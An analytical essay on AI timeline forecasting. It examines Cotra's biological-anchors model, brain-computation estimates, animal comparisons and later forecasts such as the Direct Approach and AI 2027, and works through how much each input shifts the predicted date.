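Cotra described the spread as "a couple of orders of magnitude". If that means a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, about two-thirds of the probability falls between 10^13 and 10^17, which matches Carlsmith's range, and only about one chance in 700 falls above 10^21. Carlsmith put that last chance at "less than 10%", which is consistent with one in 700 but also with a probability fifty times larger. The shape of Cotra's curve may therefore have made very high figures look less likely than Carlsmith thought they were.

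Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, next adjusted for differences between AI models and brains. A transformative model could be less general than a person, which might reduce the computing power it needs by one order of magnitude. But things people design tend to perform worse than their natural counterparts, which Cotra thought might increase it by a couple of orders of magnitude. The net effect was a tenfold increase, so she centred the size of a transformative model on 10^16 FLOP/s, with about three orders of magnitude of uncertainty about how its size would compare with the brain's.

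Evidence for the second adjustment came mostly from outside computing. Eyes capture more detail than cameras of the same size and take few resources to grow. Solar panels convert more sunlight into energy than leaves do, but take far more resources to make. Paul Christiano had compared several such pairs for her and found that human designs usually used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as the natural version and cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make.

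These comparisons are a loose guide to neural networks, since nobody has shown that the efficiency of lenses or leaves is strong evidence about the efficiency of algorithms. Cotra drew on the smaller gap because running a model is more like using a camera than building one.

Functional estimates bear on this step more directly than on the first. They are based on the operations real machines perform, so they already include those machines' inefficiency. If artificial networks are 100 times less efficient than brains, a functional estimate overstates the brain's computation by a factor of 100 but is about right for the size of an AI model that could do the brain's work. A forecaster who started from the functional method would therefore have no reason to add Cotra's penalty for poor design. The centre of Carlsmith's visual-cortex range, 2×10^15, is a fifth of Cotra's 10^16.

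### Bees and mice

Cotra also compared AI models with animals. She estimated an animal's computation from its synapses, as she had for people, then asked whether AI models of that size seemed about as capable. A mouse has roughly 10^12 synapses, so she estimated its computation at 10^12 FLOP/s, assuming that mouse and human neurons fire at similar rates. Her estimates implied that the AI models of 2020 should have been much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees. She found that this did "not seem obviously inconsistent" with what those models could do.

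Karnofsky's 2021 summary of Ajeya Cotra's work, *Forecasting transformative AI*, placed the largest models before 2020 in the range of a honeybee. It placed GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, a little below a mouse. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so at one token per second it needs 3.5×10^11 FLOP/s, about a third of the figure for a mouse.

This is a kind of functional check. Its advantage over the visual-cortex estimate is that it uses the whole bee, so there is no need to guess what share of the brain a particular ability occupies. But the machine doesn't have the bee's abilities. Cotra matched the honeybee with AlphaStar, among other models. AlphaStar is a program from the AI company DeepMind that plays the strategy game StarCraft. Reviewing the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander questioned how anyone could find the two equally impressive when their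 abilities are so different.

*How does bee learning compare with machine learning*, written in 2021 by guicost, an Open Philanthropy intern, compared how well bees and image-recognition models learn to recognise a kind of image from very few examples. The bee results came from a 2004 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which a bee entered a maze, saw a sample picture such as a landscape or a plant stem, and then chose among four pictures, one of them from the same category as the sample. Bees chose correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A small image network published in 2019 reached similar accuracy on a similar task with about a thousandth of the computation that the synapse-based estimate gave for the bee, though the bees needed far less practice.

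Applied to a human brain of 10^15 FLOP/s, the same ratio would give a model size of 10^12, which is 10,000 times smaller than Cotra's central figure. But guicost concluded only that bees and networks were close enough to support the general approach, and that Cotra's median date should perhaps move about five years earlier.

That caution was right, because the comparison counts all of the bee's computation but only one of its tasks. The network only classified images, while the bee was also flying, judging distances and watching for movement. If recognising the pictures took only 0.1% of the bee's computation, the thousandfold gap would disappear. Rohin Shah, who edited a newsletter on AI safety, added that a bee may know the right answer and fly somewhere else because it wants to. He guessed that such biases exaggerated the gap by a factor of about 50. A transformative model would then need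 a twentieth of the brain's computation, or 5×10^13 FLOP/s.

Such a gap may arise because the synapse-based estimate is too high, because artificial networks are more efficient than brains, or because the task uses little of the animal's brain. The first two have the same effect on a forecast, since both mean that a smaller model will be enough. But the bee result can't confirm the 10^15 figure for the human brain, because an error in the number of operations per spike and an opposite error about AI's efficiency could cancel out.

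The comparison between AI models and animals has become harder to judge as models have improved. When generating text at the speed of normal speech, DeepSeek-V3 uses less computation than Cotra assigned to a mouse. If programming is the test, her conversion greatly overestimates the computation AI needs, but the mouse might do better on a test of running, climbing and finding food.

### Six anchors

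Running a model is only the start. In 2020 the Fugaku supercomputer was already forty times as powerful as Cotra's transformative model required. To estimate training, she multiplied three things:

Training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × horizon length × number of data points

A subjective second is the time in which a model processes as much data as a person does in one second. The horizon is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. This can be clear almost at once when the task is predicting the next word, but might take years when the task is learning to run a company. The number of data points grows with the number of parameters, though a little more slowly.

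She illustrated the formula with a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She guessed that it would have to be larger than a bee's brain but could be smaller than a mouse's, and gave it 10^11 FLOP/s and 3×10^9 parameters. With a horizon of one hour:

10^11 × 3,600 × 1,700 × (3×10^9)^0.8 ≈ 2×10^25 FLOP

At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, this comes to about $200 million, and she wasn't surprised that nobody had paid it.

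Cotra estimated the number of parameters in a transformative model by dividing 10^16 by about 30. The divisor is based partly on typical network designs and partly on how many times per second the model would use each parameter. For the latter, she considered Carlsmith's firing rates and the speed of human speech and reactions. This gave 3×10^14 parameters, close to the number of synapses in a brain. The brain figure therefore enters the formula twice, through the computation needed to run the model and through the amount of data the model needs.

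Because she was unsure how training would go, she used six hypotheses, which she called anchors, and gave each a probability.

| Anchor | Weight | Median training FLOP | What it takes from brain FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10^28 | The brain's total computation up to age 32 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 20% | 10^31 | Model size and amount of data |
| Genome | 10% | 3×10^33 | Model size only |
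| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | 3×10^34 | Model size and amount of data |
| Neural network, long horizon | 15% | 10^38 | Model size and amount of data |
| Evolution | 10% | 10^41 | Nothing from humans; uses worms |
| None of these | 10% | Higher than all six | Nothing |

The three neural-network anchors in Cotra's forecast differ only in their horizons, which have midpoints of about half a minute, nine hours and a year. Together, these anchors have 65% of the weight. The weights given here come from Cotra's own document. Epoch AI's summary of the forecast swaps the weights for the short and long horizons.

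The lifetime anchor treats childhood as a training run. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds performs 10^24 FLOP in total. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, partly because AI models need much more data than people do. She then lowered the probability of low totals, because companies could already afford that much computation and had not produced anything transformative.

The genome anchor keeps the model at 10^16 FLOP/s but gives it only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5×10^8. Cotra counted a comparison with mice against this anchor. Mice and people have genomes of nearly the same size, so if the genome set the amount of training data, the video-game model should have cost less than $3 million to train. Researchers had tried to build models that learn complex skills that quickly, without success.

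Five anchors, with 80% of the weight, depend on the human brain's FLOP/s. Hadshar, who compared Cotra's inputs with those of a forecasting tournament, describes every type of anchor as relying on that estimate. The evolution anchor is an exception. To calculate the computation in all the nervous systems that ever led up to ours, Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was like a nematode worm, at 10^4 FLOP/s, and that 10^21 of them were alive at any time:

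10^4 FLOP/s × 10^21 animals × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

But the figure for the worm is close to what its roughly 7,500 synapses would give at about one FLOP per second each. So 90% of the weight depends on the same conversion from synapses to operations, though only 80% depends on the human brain.

Evidence from existing AI systems did influence both ends of her distribution. At the low end, she gave almost no probability to totals below 10^23 FLOP, the amount used to train AlphaStar, and reduced the probability of totals up to 10^27 FLOP. This removed about 30% of the probability under the lifetime anchor and 10% under the short-horizon one. At the high end, she put the chance that all six anchors were too low at only 10%, partly because neural networks had made good progress on recognising objects and controlling movement with far less computation than evolution had used to produce those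 abilities.

Both arguments resemble the functional method, since they start from what a machine can already do. But they concern training compute, so they provide little evidence about whether 10^15 is the right estimate for the brain.

Cotra combined this distribution with forecasts of cheaper chips, better algorithms and larger budgets to get a date. Her estimate of the computation needed for training spanned about 22 orders of magnitude, and her median date was 2050. She called the numbers "very much in flux" when she released the work in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). Hadshar reports that Cotra's median had moved to 2040 by August 2022. Cotra's main reasons, given in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), were that less demanding systems might be transformative and that shorter horizons might be enough to train them. She did not cite a new estimate of the brain's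 computing power as a reason.

### Forecasts since 2023

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, used the brain figure indirectly, through Cotra's anchors. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About AI Takeoff Speeds* (2023) models how quickly AI might go from being able to do a fifth of cognitive work to all of it, and how automated research would speed up the final stretch. Drawing on the anchors, he assumed that training AI to do all cognitive work would take about 10^36 FLOP with the algorithms of the time. His preferred settings gave 2040 as the date for such AI.

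Epoch AI's *GATE* also takes its central training requirement from Cotra. With its median settings, full automation arrives in 2034, though Epoch offers the model mainly for exploring how automation would affect the economy. The functional method is barely visible in either model. Anyone who changes the training requirement is changing a number based on a synapse count, Carlsmith's judgement, and Cotra's later tenfold adjustment and horizons.

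Epoch had already tried to forecast AI timelines without estimating the brain's computing power, in Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu's *The Direct Approach* (2023). The method starts from scaling laws, which describe how a language model's errors in predicting text shrink as training compute grows. The better a model predicts human writing, the more of its output a reader needs to see to tell it from a person's.

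The size of the remaining error says how much. Suppose each token gives an ideal judge an average of 0.001 units of evidence, measured in natural logarithms, that a machine wrote the text. To reach odds of ten to one, the judge needs:

ln(10) ÷ 0.001 ≈ 2,300 tokens

Human readers are less perceptive than an ideal judge, so they would need more text to recognize a model's writing. Barnett and Besiroglu argued that if a model could write something as long as a scientific paper that readers couldn't tell from human writing, it could probably do the work that goes into a paper. The forecaster chooses a length, uses the scaling law to find how much training compute is needed to reach it, and estimates when that much compute will be available. The default settings gave a date in the early 2030s.

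This approach resembles the functional method in comparing a machine's output with a person's, but it compares whole pieces of human work, so it doesn't require choosing a brain region or a scaling factor. But someone still has to guess how long a convincing text must be and how much worse a human judge is than an ideal one at telling machine text from human text. The scaling laws also describe how well models predict existing text, which may be a poor guide to how well they can do new research. Barnett and Besiroglu treated the result as a rough upper limit on the compute required, because a model might become able to do the work long before its writing was that hard to tell from a person's.

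The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, relied even less on comparisons with the brain. For its scenario *AI 2027* (2025), Eli Lifland and colleagues forecast when AI would outperform the best human programmers. They relied largely on measurements by the research organisation METR, which times how long people take to finish software tasks and finds the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. One of their methods extended the trend until AI could handle the longest projects. Another estimated when AI would do well on a set of research-engineering tests, then added time for the gaps between those tests and real work. Lifland's own runs of the two methods gave median dates of about 2027 and 2028, respectively.

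The group's next version, the *AI Futures Model*, came out at the end of 2025. It forecast full automation of coding about three years later than the previous version had, mostly because the group now expected less help from AI before then. The group revised its inputs again in 2026 and still started from task lengths. Like Cotra's model, the *AI Futures Model* tracks how training compute grows and algorithms improve, but it does not use biology to fix in advance the total compute at which AI becomes capable enough.

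In the *AI Futures Model*, forecasters estimate how long a project an AI must be able to finish before it can replace a programming team, rather than estimating the brain's FLOP/s. Reasonable answers range from months to many years. Forecasters can keep checking the trend against AI progress on measured tasks, and no such check exists for the brain's FLOP/s, but that progress doesn't settle how long the projects must be.

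## How far the choice of method moves a forecast

Replacing one brain estimate with another moves a forecast date by an amount that depends on how fast computing power grows. If the new estimate is *R* times the old one, and the computing power a developer can use multiplies by *g* every year, the delay in years is:

log *R* ÷ log *g*

The same gap between two estimates can therefore mean a few years or a few decades.

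### When hardware has to match the brain

If AI arrives when hardware matches the brain, as the early forecasts assumed, a hundredfold higher requirement takes another 6.64 doublings of computing power per dollar. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years, according to Epoch AI's summary of her work:

6.64 doublings × 2.5 years = 16.6 years

Scott Alexander's 2022 review for Astral Codex Ten took one halving every 3.5 years as the current rate, at which the delay from a hundredfold error grows to 23 years. Such an error mattered less for forecasts in the 1980s. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a critique written as a dialogue by the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, includes an imaginary Moravec who dismisses an error of three orders of magnitude as "just 10 years of Moore's Law". That means a doubling every year, which would cut the delay from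 a hundredfold error to less than seven years.

These calculations assume a fixed budget. A developer who spends ten times as much needs 3.3 fewer doublings, which saves about eight years at Cotra's rate.

### When the forecast includes training

In Cotra's formula, a higher brain estimate raises both the model's running cost and the amount of data it needs, which grows as the model's size to the power 0.8. For a hundredfold increase in brain FLOP/s:

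100 × 100^0.8 = 100^1.8 ≈ 4,000

This increase is much larger than the one in the hardware forecast, but the delay is usually shorter because Cotra counted rising budgets and better algorithms as well as cheaper chips. Forecasters combine all three into "effective compute". A 4,000-fold increase takes 3.6 years if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and 6 years if it grows fourfold.

Recent growth has been close to the faster rate. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, Astral Codex Ten, 2026) reports John Crox's comparison of Tom Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. The computation used for the largest training runs grew 3.6-fold a year, and algorithms became about three times as efficient each year, for combined growth of 10.7-fold a year.

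| Yearly growth in effective compute | Where the rate comes from | Delay if the brain estimate is 100 times higher |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 | 9.2 years |
| 3.6-fold | The growth Cotra and Davidson expected | 6.5 years |
| 10.7-fold | Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 | 3.5 years |

The 2.5-fold rate combines the falling price of computation with algorithms that double in efficiency every two to three years and spending that doubles every two years. Cotra also expected growth to slow, with spending capped at 1% of the largest economy's GDP and prices leveling off after falling by six orders of magnitude. A higher brain estimate would add more years to the forecast if the computing requirement lay beyond those limits, and the requirement might then never be met.

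Cotra's exponent of 0.8 may be too low. In 2022 DeepMind found that developers get the best results from a given amount of training compute by increasing data in direct proportion to parameters. Jacob Hilton, commenting on a post about the finding, nostalgebraist's *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), calculated that a model 100,000 times larger than those of the time would need ten times as much training compute as Cotra's formula gave. If data grows in direct proportion to parameters, a hundredfold higher brain estimate raises training compute 10,000-fold instead of 4,000-fold. At recent growth rates, the difference adds only about five months.

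In the same discussion, nostalgebraist pointed out that DeepMind's discovery pushes Cotra's forecast later, even though it should bring advanced AI closer by letting developers train better models for the same money. Cotra's method uses the brain estimate to fix the model's size, and a model of that size now needs more data. The forecast depends on when a model of that size can be trained, however capable smaller models become. The practical effect was small because Cotra had allowed for a wide range of exponents, including 1.

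The 4,000-fold increase applies only to Cotra's neural-network anchors, which have 65% of the weight. Her lifetime and genome anchors would rise a hundredfold, and the evolution anchor wouldn't change unless the estimate for the worm changed too. The weighted average increase in the requirement would be about 2.6 orders of magnitude instead of 3.6, which takes about two and a half years at recent growth rates.

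### Swapping one method for another

The same arithmetic gives the effect of replacing Cotra's synapse-based 10^15 FLOP/s with the centre of each functional range. The last two columns use her neural-network formula.

| Functional estimate | Centre, FLOP/s | Hardware forecast, price halving every 2.5 years | Training forecast, 3.6-fold growth | Training forecast, 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
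| Moravec's retina | 3×10^13 | 12 years earlier | 4.9 years earlier | 2.6 years earlier |
| Visual cortex | 2×10^15 | 2.5 years later | 1 year later | 6 months later |
| Retinal networks | 10^18 | 25 years later | 9.7 years later | 5.2 years later |

Switching from the synapse-based estimate to the one based on the visual cortex hardly changes the forecast date, but switching between the two retina-based estimates changes it by almost eight years, even at the fastest growth rate. A forecaster's choice of functional estimate can therefore matter more than the choice between synapse-based and functional methods.

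Even the direction of the visual-cortex shift is uncertain. The table includes Cotra's tenfold penalty for inefficient human designs, which is unnecessary with a functional estimate. Without the penalty, training would take about one-eighteenth of the computation Cotra assumed, and the date would come 1.2 years earlier at 10.7-fold growth.

Other inputs were just as uncertain. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. Her case for a long horizon was that a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution tuned that ability over generations lasting months or years, so it might take about as long to tell which of two models learns better. But trainers might avoid the wait by rewarding good intermediate steps, or by teaching a model short pieces of reasoning that it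 could chain together.

Lengthening the horizon from one second to three years raises training compute by eight orders of magnitude, or 7.8 years of recent growth. Moving the brain estimate from the bottom to the top of the synapse-based range, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, raises training compute by 7.2 orders of magnitude, or 7 years. The brain estimate matters nearly as much as the horizon if the whole range is plausible, but much less if the true figure is within a factor of ten of 10^15 FLOP/s.

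Cotra's conversion from FLOP/s to parameters also added uncertainty. She thought each parameter might account for 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP/s, so a model running at 10^16 FLOP/s could have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. The difference in data alone moves the forecast by about three years.

### What made Cotra's date too late

Most forecasters now expect advanced AI well before Cotra's original median of about 2050. Astral Codex Ten attributes most of the difference to growth rates. Cotra and Davidson estimated spending and chip prices fairly accurately, but they didn't account for training runs getting longer, which also added computation. Their largest error was in algorithmic progress, which they put at about 30% a year when it was closer to 200%.

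Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Her estimate came mostly from a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much training it took to match AlexNet's accuracy at labelling pictures. The amount had halved about every 16 months, a 68% gain in efficiency each year. Cotra assumed a slower halving, every two to three years, because she expected progress to be harder on a transformative model than on a simple test that many researchers were trying to improve. Later research suggested that improvement is instead faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found the best tricks.

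The error in the growth rate was large enough to outweigh a big error in the brain estimate. Alexander puts the gap between the models of 2020 and advanced AI at about twelve orders of magnitude of effective compute. Closing it takes 21.6 years if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, and 11.7 years if it grows 10.7-fold. At the slower rate, the brain estimate would have had to be about a thousand times too high to cause the same ten-year error.

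When Crox put Epoch's growth rates into Davidson's model, it gave 2030 instead of a date in the early 2040s. Alexander also reports that keeping only Cotra's anchor for a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes her result, because the higher and lower anchors roughly cancel out. He concludes that the disputes over anchors mattered little.

That test doesn't vary the brain estimate, though, because the remaining anchor and most of those removed are based on the same 10^15 FLOP/s. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued that the training requirement was by far the most important input. He could get a median of about 2030 by changing it and keeping Cotra's growth rates. Two different corrections therefore give the same date, but nobody yet knows how much training compute a transformative model needs, so reaching that date with one correction doesn't show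 that the other was unnecessary. The error in the growth rates is better established because people have since measured those rates.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had 169 participants, 80 of them "superforecasters" with strong records on earlier questions. They predicted chip prices, spending on the largest training run, and the efficiency of training image classifiers, but not the brain's computing power. When Hadshar and the institute put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model, it gave a 35% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Cotra's own inputs gave about 46% by 2050. The model's median date moved more than 20 years later without any change to the brain estimate.

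The superforecasters' inputs turned out less accurate than Cotra's. Epoch estimated that OpenAI spent about $50 million training GPT-4 in 2022, more than the superforecasters had expected anyone to spend by the end of 2024. They also gave longer timelines when the institute asked about AI directly, so their inputs weren't a full forecast of their own.

Testing a model by changing several inputs at once can hide how much each one matters. In his 2022 review, Alexander reweighted the anchors, cut the spending cap to a tenth of its value, and assumed lower economic growth, a slower fall in chip prices and faster algorithmic progress. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. Faster algorithmic progress had offset some of the other changes, so the small shift made the forecast look less sensitive to its inputs than it was. The same year, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation,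 pointed out that Cotra had used single values for the rates of progress in prices and algorithms, rather than probability distributions, which would have shown how uncertain the date was.

### Yudkowsky's objection

In his dialogue, Yudkowsky argues that no brain estimate, however accurate, could predict when AI will arrive. He says the date depends on the computing power available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power they would need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can extrapolate the available computing power from a graph. A brain estimate doesn't supply the other two, because it describes what evolution needed, and evolution's methods differ from those of engineers.

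Yudkowsky's main comparison is with energy. Nobody would predict that AI will arrive when computers can draw the brain's 20 watts, because people know how differently brains and chips use energy. He expects brains and AI to use computation just as differently, and thinks forecasts based on matching the brain's computation seem reasonable only because people don't know how either would use it.

Yudkowsky gave some reasons to expect a brain and a chip to need different amounts of computation for the same task. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so a brain can take only about 100 steps in a row when it recognises something quickly, and it compensates by doing a huge number of things at once. A chip can do a billion steps in a row. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse is often impossible, so some tasks that take a brain a great many operations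 might take a chip very few. Yudkowsky was confident that a skilled enough designer could match the brain with less computation than it uses, but he thought this was almost no help in predicting when anyone would have that skill.

He also questioned how quickly the forecast assumed algorithms would improve. If efficiency doubled only every two or three years, he argued, researchers should be able to reproduce the AI of 2021 with the methods of 2006 and about 50 times as much computation. He found this implausible, since nobody in 2006 knew how to train very deep networks. This criticism was more useful than the one about brains, because it concerned the input that later proved least accurate.

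Cotra had anticipated part of the objection. Her report estimates when developers could afford to build AI by training one enormous model, without assuming that they will do so, since someone may have found a cheaper way by then. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, then a chief executive of Open Philanthropy, accepts most of the specific criticisms he had heard but defends the method on similar grounds. A very high estimate can still be useful if it shows that even a crude, expensive approach would become affordable this century.

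Yudkowsky answered that an upper limit has to come from a method that works. He suspected that a GPT-style model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. That now looks wrong, since models descended from GPT-3 write software and prove new theorems. Alexander found in 2026 that the trends had mostly held and that the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected had not appeared. He also said Yudkowsky was right that AI would probably come before 2050, through either existing methods or new ones.

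Karnofsky also replied to the energy comparison, saying he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power, and if machines had begun to show insect-like abilities at about an insect's power consumption. Computation came much closer to meeting those conditions. This is a good answer to the claim that computation is irrelevant, but it supports only a rough connection between computation and ability, not a conversion rate between brains and machines. Karnofsky didn't think Cotra's forecast should persuade someone who expected AI sooner for unrelated reasons.

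### What agreement adds to a forecast

In his 2022 review, Alexander illustrated Yudkowsky's point with a Victorian scientist who wants to know when people will build spaceships. The moon travels through space, so the scientist predicts that ships will too once they are as big as the moon. Two careful ways of measuring the moon would agree closely, but their agreement would not improve the prediction. Yudkowsky makes the same complaint about Cotra's several anchors: "Doing a fundamentally wrong thing in several different ways will not save you".

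The brain isn't as poor a guide as the moon, because making AI models larger has made them more capable, while making ships larger never brought them nearer to space. But a forecast still has to convert the brain's computation into a machine's. Suppose that Cotra's uncertainty about the brain has a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, that her uncertainty about the conversion has one of three, and that the two errors are unrelated. The uncertainty about the size of a transformative model is then:

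√(2² + 3²) = 3.6 orders of magnitude

If agreement between the two methods halved the uncertainty about the brain's FLOP/s, the total uncertainty would fall only to 3.2. Removing the uncertainty about the brain completely would still leave a total of 3. At recent growth rates, even knowing the brain's FLOP/s exactly would reduce the standard deviation of the forecast date only from 6.3 years to 5.2.

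Agreement among forecast dates can mislead in the same way. Alexander noticed in 2022 that four of Cotra's six anchors gave dates within 20 years of 2050. The median forecast was 2052 on the forecasting site Metaculus and 2062 in a survey of 352 AI researchers. He wondered whether so many methods were converging on the truth or on a date that sounded reasonable. Cotra's anchors all used similar forecasts of prices, spending and algorithms, so underestimating algorithmic progress made all their dates too late.

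Part of Yudkowsky's objection does not apply to functional estimates, because they count a real machine's operations. But the conversion problem arises again when a forecaster scales that count up to the whole brain.
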